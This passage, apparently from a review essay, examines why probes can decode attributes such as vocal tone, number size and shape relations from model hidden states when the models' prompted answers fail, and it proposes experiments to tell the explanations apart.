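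Networks have plenty of room to preserve the sound. The mel-spectrogram of a four-second whisper contains about 51,000 numbers, and each layer of Qwen2-Audio's encoder holds 256,000 for the same clip. A layer with random weights has just as much room. Harding (2023) notes in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* that hidden states lose relatively little of the input. Any attribute a listener could hear may therefore be decodable in some layer, whether or not the model uses it.

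The inequality also makes some gap likely, because the best possible probe on the final hidden state can never do worse than the answer the model computes from that state.

But the data-processing inequality assumes a reader with unlimited power, and processing can make information easier for a more limited reader to use. Suppose pitch stays flat in half of a set of clips, rises by four semitones from the first half of the clip to the second in a quarter of them, and falls by four semitones in the rest. A linear classifier receives the average pitch of each half and has to tell flat clips from changing ones. It can separate the flat clips from the rises or from the falls, but not from both, so it is right at most 75 per cent of the time. If a layer first computes the size of the change, the classifier can be right every time, even though the layer has added no information and has discarded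 the direction of the change.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, measured a gain of this kind in text models. They gave the models technical drawings as lists of shapes and coordinates, and trained probes to identify which of eight relations, such as parallel or tangent, held between two shapes. Guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.125, and a linear classifier on the raw numbers scored 0.372. Linear probes scored between 0.475 and 0.546 on untrained networks, and between 0.678 and 0.720 on the trained models. Training on text therefore made the relations much easier for a linear classifier to recover.

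However, boosted decision trees, which can combine numbers in non-linear ways, scored 0.697 on the raw numbers without any language model. A probe score of 0.7 therefore doesn't show that the language model computed anything an ordinary classifier couldn't. The model's contribution is clearer when labels are scarce. With 400 labelled pairs, the trees scored at most 0.484, while probes on three of the models scored between 0.611 and 0.627.

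### When the question is at fault

The elicitation view is most convincing when a model's own output contains the missing information, because nobody has to train a classifier to find it. Hu and Levy tested this with text. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned English grammar should give "are" a higher probability than "is". A researcher can read these probabilities directly, or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is likely to come next. Answering the question also requires the ability to report on a quoted phrase instead of just continuing it.

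Hu and Levy tested six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, both by measuring the models' probabilities directly and by asking them questions. The direct measurements nearly always did at least as well as the questions, and the two methods tended to agree less as the question became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a failed prompt cannot prove that a model lacks a piece of linguistic knowledge.

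Hu and Levy relate this to the distinction in linguistics between *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, and *performance*, what the speaker does on a particular occasion. In a language model, competence would be the probabilities it gives to sentences, and performance would be its answers to prompts. They also discuss an objection by the linguist Roni Katzir. A person can correct a slip given more time, but a model always computes its probabilities in full, so Katzir argues that its failures must be failures of competence. Hu and Levy point out that examples in the prompt, or written reasoning before the answer, can correct a model's errors.

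This evidence applies only partly to probes. Hu and Levy measure competence at the model's output, but a probe can read a middle layer. The model may never convert the information in that layer into a probability. In the speech experiments on emotion, even a fitted rule that made better use of the option scores left much of the gap unexplained.

An experiment with video better supports the elicitation view. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) replaced the soundtracks of some videos with unrelated ones and asked a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni to describe what it saw and heard. Another language model scored how faithfully the descriptions reported the sounds, giving an average of 60 per cent with the original soundtrack and 23 per cent with an unrelated one. Yet when the researchers applied the logit lens to the audio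 positions, words such as "drill" and "horse" appeared in the last five layers. These words scored 61.4 per cent for capturing the true sounds.

The label view cannot explain this result, because the logit lens does not learn from labels. The researchers also stopped the generated words from attending to the video in the late layers. The model then described the unrelated soundtracks much more accurately, approaching its accuracy on original soundtracks. Blocking the video cannot add information about the sound, so the model must already have had that information, and the video must have interfered with its use.

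The scores of 61.4 and 23 per cent are not directly comparable, because the lens gives a word at every audio position and layer and so has many chances to include the right one. Scoring its words against the sounds of a different clip would show how many matches occur by chance. The experiment was also mainly about sounds other than speech.

### Information that a network does not need

Networks can also retain information that doesn't help with the task they were trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on a network trained on this version still identified the tense of new sentences 82.8 per cent of the time, compared with 82.9 per cent when the network's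 training data included both tenses.

Much of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the networks started with. With random starting vectors, the figures were 63.1 and 63.8 per cent, against 50 for guessing. In a further experiment with artificial strings, the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of them. The letter had no bearing on the task, but probes could still detect it well above chance. Probes may likewise detect tone of voice in an encoder that learned to transcribe speech, even if transcription doesn't depend on it.

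These results fit the warning in Belinkov's review that a successful probe does not show that the model uses what the probe finds. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested directly whether BERT uses such information by removing it. They trained a linear probe, deleted the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes did little better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict words. The table shows the results in per cent. Before any removal, BERT predicted words with about 94 per cent accuracy.

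| Property | Probe | Most common label | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about phrase boundaries did not harm BERT's ability to reproduce visible words, although a probe could recover the boundaries quite well. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use this information in earlier layers. But when BERT had to fill in hidden words, removing the information lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points, slightly more than removing random directions did.

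Their removal method is flawed because it can delete hundreds of directions and damage much else in the hidden state. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for grammatical relations between words. Removing the relevant directions reduced word prediction accuracy to 8.7 per cent, but removing equally many random ones reduced it to 4.7 per cent, so this test could not show that BERT used the relations. With LEACE, the method that Billa used to remove pitch and loudness, accuracy was 86.8 per cent after removing the relations and 93.7 per cent after the random removal, which suggests that BERT used the relations. The flaw does not undermine the finding about phrase boundaries, because deleting too much should have made word prediction worse, and it did not.

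### When a decodable state is a representation

Philosophers disagree about whether carrying information is enough for representation. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes a long tradition that bases representation on information, in the sense that smoke carries information about fire. If that is right, a successful probe is direct evidence that a model represents something, which is probably the best philosophical argument for the elicitation view. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that information is not enough. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age, but representation requires a state whose content affects what the system does.

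Harding turns this requirement into three tests. For hidden states to represent a speaking style, such as whispering, in a given task:

- they must carry information about the style, which a successful probe can show;
- the model must use that information, so that an edit that reduces it, and leaves other properties alone, makes the output worse;
- they must be capable of misrepresenting the style, so that correcting such an error makes the output better.

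Nobody knows exactly how the later layers read a hidden state, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for them. An edit counts as reducing the information only if it makes every plausible probe less certain. A probe is plausible if the later layers could work in a similar way. A probe that memorises examples, for instance, would be a poor stand-in.

These tests are hard to apply when a gap is very wide. If a model's answers about style are no better than guessing, removing style from its hidden states cannot make the answers worse. The correction test is also of little help if a probe already identifies the whisper with near certainty, because the state then seems to contain no error to correct. The gap probably arises because the later layers don't extract style from the state as the probe does, at least when the model is answering this question.

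A researcher could then test whether the model uses the information in another task, such as replying to the speaker instead of naming the speaking style. A model might adapt its replies to a whisper without being able to name it. Conversely, some commercial voice products could identify fear or distress when asked but did not act on it. Whether a model "knows" the tone can therefore depend on the task.

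According to *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025), a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. Yetman does not present these conditions as necessary, so failing one does not prove that a representation is absent. The behaviour need not be successful. Someone who consistently reads a map of Toronto with the compass reversed will get lost, but is still using the map. Similarly, a model that reliably called sad voices "sleepy" could be using a representation of sadness, whereas answering "neutral" to every clip would be no evidence of one. Yetman leaves open whether such representations amount to knowledge.

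### Numbers, requests and shapes

Recent studies of text models have found gaps as wide as those in speech. The table gives accuracies in per cent, except for the shapes task, which uses macro-F1 multiplied by 100. The last column shows results from classifiers that did not use the tested model.

| Task | Chance | Probe | Prompted answer | Separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two numbers | 50 | 93.5–98.9 | 50.0–70.0 | – |
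| Requirements of a request | 12.5 | 92.5–94.8 | 54.4–69.5 | 83.3–86.0 |
| Relation between two shapes | 12.5 | 68.3–72.5 | 2.8–34.4 | 69.7 |

Yuchi and colleagues probed seven models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each and also asked them questions such as whether 5.7 × 10² or 580 is larger, giving them one worked example. Two of the models almost always chose the second number, whatever the values. The models made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation, and more examples improved their results on mixed notation, so at least part of the failure seems to come from how the question was asked.

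The comparison probe might have compared the numbers itself, since linear probes could recover the size of each number and subtraction is linear. But in four of the seven models, it did much better than a comparison of the recovered sizes, including for numbers close together, which suggests that those models had compared the numbers. The size probes generalised poorly between notations. A probe trained on ordinary decimals explained only 56 per cent of the variance for numbers in scientific notation, and one trained on scientific notation explained 34 per cent for decimals, although a probe trained on both explained over 99 per cent.

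The label view explains more of the gap for requests. Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, classified requests to an AI system by whether they need outside information, whether they need processing such as arithmetic, and whether they change anything in the world. For Llama 3.1 8B, a probe got all three labels right for 94.0 per cent of requests, while the model's answers got all three right for 68.0 per cent. A classifier that used only words and sequences of letters scored 86.0 per cent, so labelled examples are enough to gain about 18 of the 26 points without a language model.

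Some of the labels also follow conventions. For example, "Find a hotel" is labeled as changing nothing, even if the user intends to book a room. The prompt included this rule with four examples, while the probe had 1,600 examples to learn how the rules apply from.

The probes found more than superficial cues. On 220 requests with misleading wording, their accuracy fell to between 58 and 62 per cent, but the text classifiers scored only 36 to 39 per cent. One of these requests was for the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock". The wording suggests a need to look up live data, but the request itself included the number. Choo and colleagues did not report prompted answers for the misleading requests, so the size of the gap on them is unknown.

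For shapes, the separate classifier does as well as the probes, but the models' poor answers still need an explanation. Mistral 7B answered "coincident" 99.8 per cent of the time. Correcting for such preferences raised the models' scores only to between 14 and 38, so most of the gap remained. Liang and colleagues also tried to steer three of the models by adding the average difference between two classes to their hidden states. Steering rarely produced the intended answer and was not consistently better than adding random directions.

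### What successful fine-tuning proves

A small amount of training can close much of these gaps. Fine-tuning raised average accuracy on number comparison from 57.3 to 91.6 per cent. Fine-tuning on 400 labelled pairs raised the prompted scores for shapes from 9–14 to 64–70 in the three models tested. This could mean that the models already had the knowledge and only had to learn how to express it.

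However, as with the repaired speech models, fine-tuning may have changed the hidden states themselves. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this about their own result. Yuchi and colleagues trained a probe together with the model to make the hidden states better suited to the comparison. This improved the answers further in six of the seven models, bringing the average to 94.8 per cent.

Freezing most of the model does not solve the problem. Training only the final output step amounts to training a linear classifier on fixed hidden states, which is another probe. Training more than that may teach the model something new.

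The number of examples that fine-tuning needs is more informative. On the same 400 pairs of shapes, the fine-tuned models did far better than the decision trees. The models' earlier training had therefore given them a large advantage, even if they had not yet represented the relations. Fine-tuning an untrained network on the same pairs would show how much of the advantage comes from that training.

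### Tests that would separate the views

For speech, the first test is to train a strong classifier on the spectrogram, using the same labels as the probe and several training set sizes. If the classifier matches the probe at every size, what the probe learned from its labels is enough to explain its success. If the probe does better only when labels are scarce, this suggests that the model makes the attribute easier to learn. If the probe does better even when labels are plentiful, the model probably extracts patterns from the sound that a classifier would not readily learn from the labels alone.

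Researchers can also look for the attribute without labels, using the logit lens or the option scores, and repeat the test with mismatched recordings as a control. If the right answer scores higher only with the matching recording, the model itself must have connected the sound with the word for the attribute. A failure is less informative, because both methods can miss information that a probe would find.

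A researcher could test the elicitation view more directly by asking in a different way. Following Hu and Levy, they could play the model the same sentence in a calm voice and a frightened one, then compare the probabilities it assigns to two replies, "Are you safe?" and "Sounds good". If the frightened voice makes "Are you safe?" more probable in a model that cannot name the emotion, the direct question understates what the model can use. If the voice has no effect on many different tasks, the elicitation view becomes much less plausible, although another task might still reveal an effect.

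The use view requires evidence that tone information has a selective causal effect on the model's output. To test this, researchers would choose a task where tone already affects the output, remove the directions that carry tone, and compare the result with removing the same number of random directions. If replies stop depending on tone but the model can still transcribe the words, it was using that information. If transcription also fails, the edit did too much damage to show whether the model was using tone. If nothing changes, the model doesn't need those directions at that layer for that task, though it may have the same information elsewhere.

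The last test is to apply the probe, without retraining, to new speakers in a corpus with different scripts and equipment, and to ask the model about the same clips. This measures the gap more fairly because the probe was trained on the first corpus, while the prompted answers did not depend on training on it. If the probe still does much better than the model, it has learned more than the peculiarities of the first corpus, although its success may still depend on the labels. If its lead disappears, most of the original gap probably came from fitting the first corpus.
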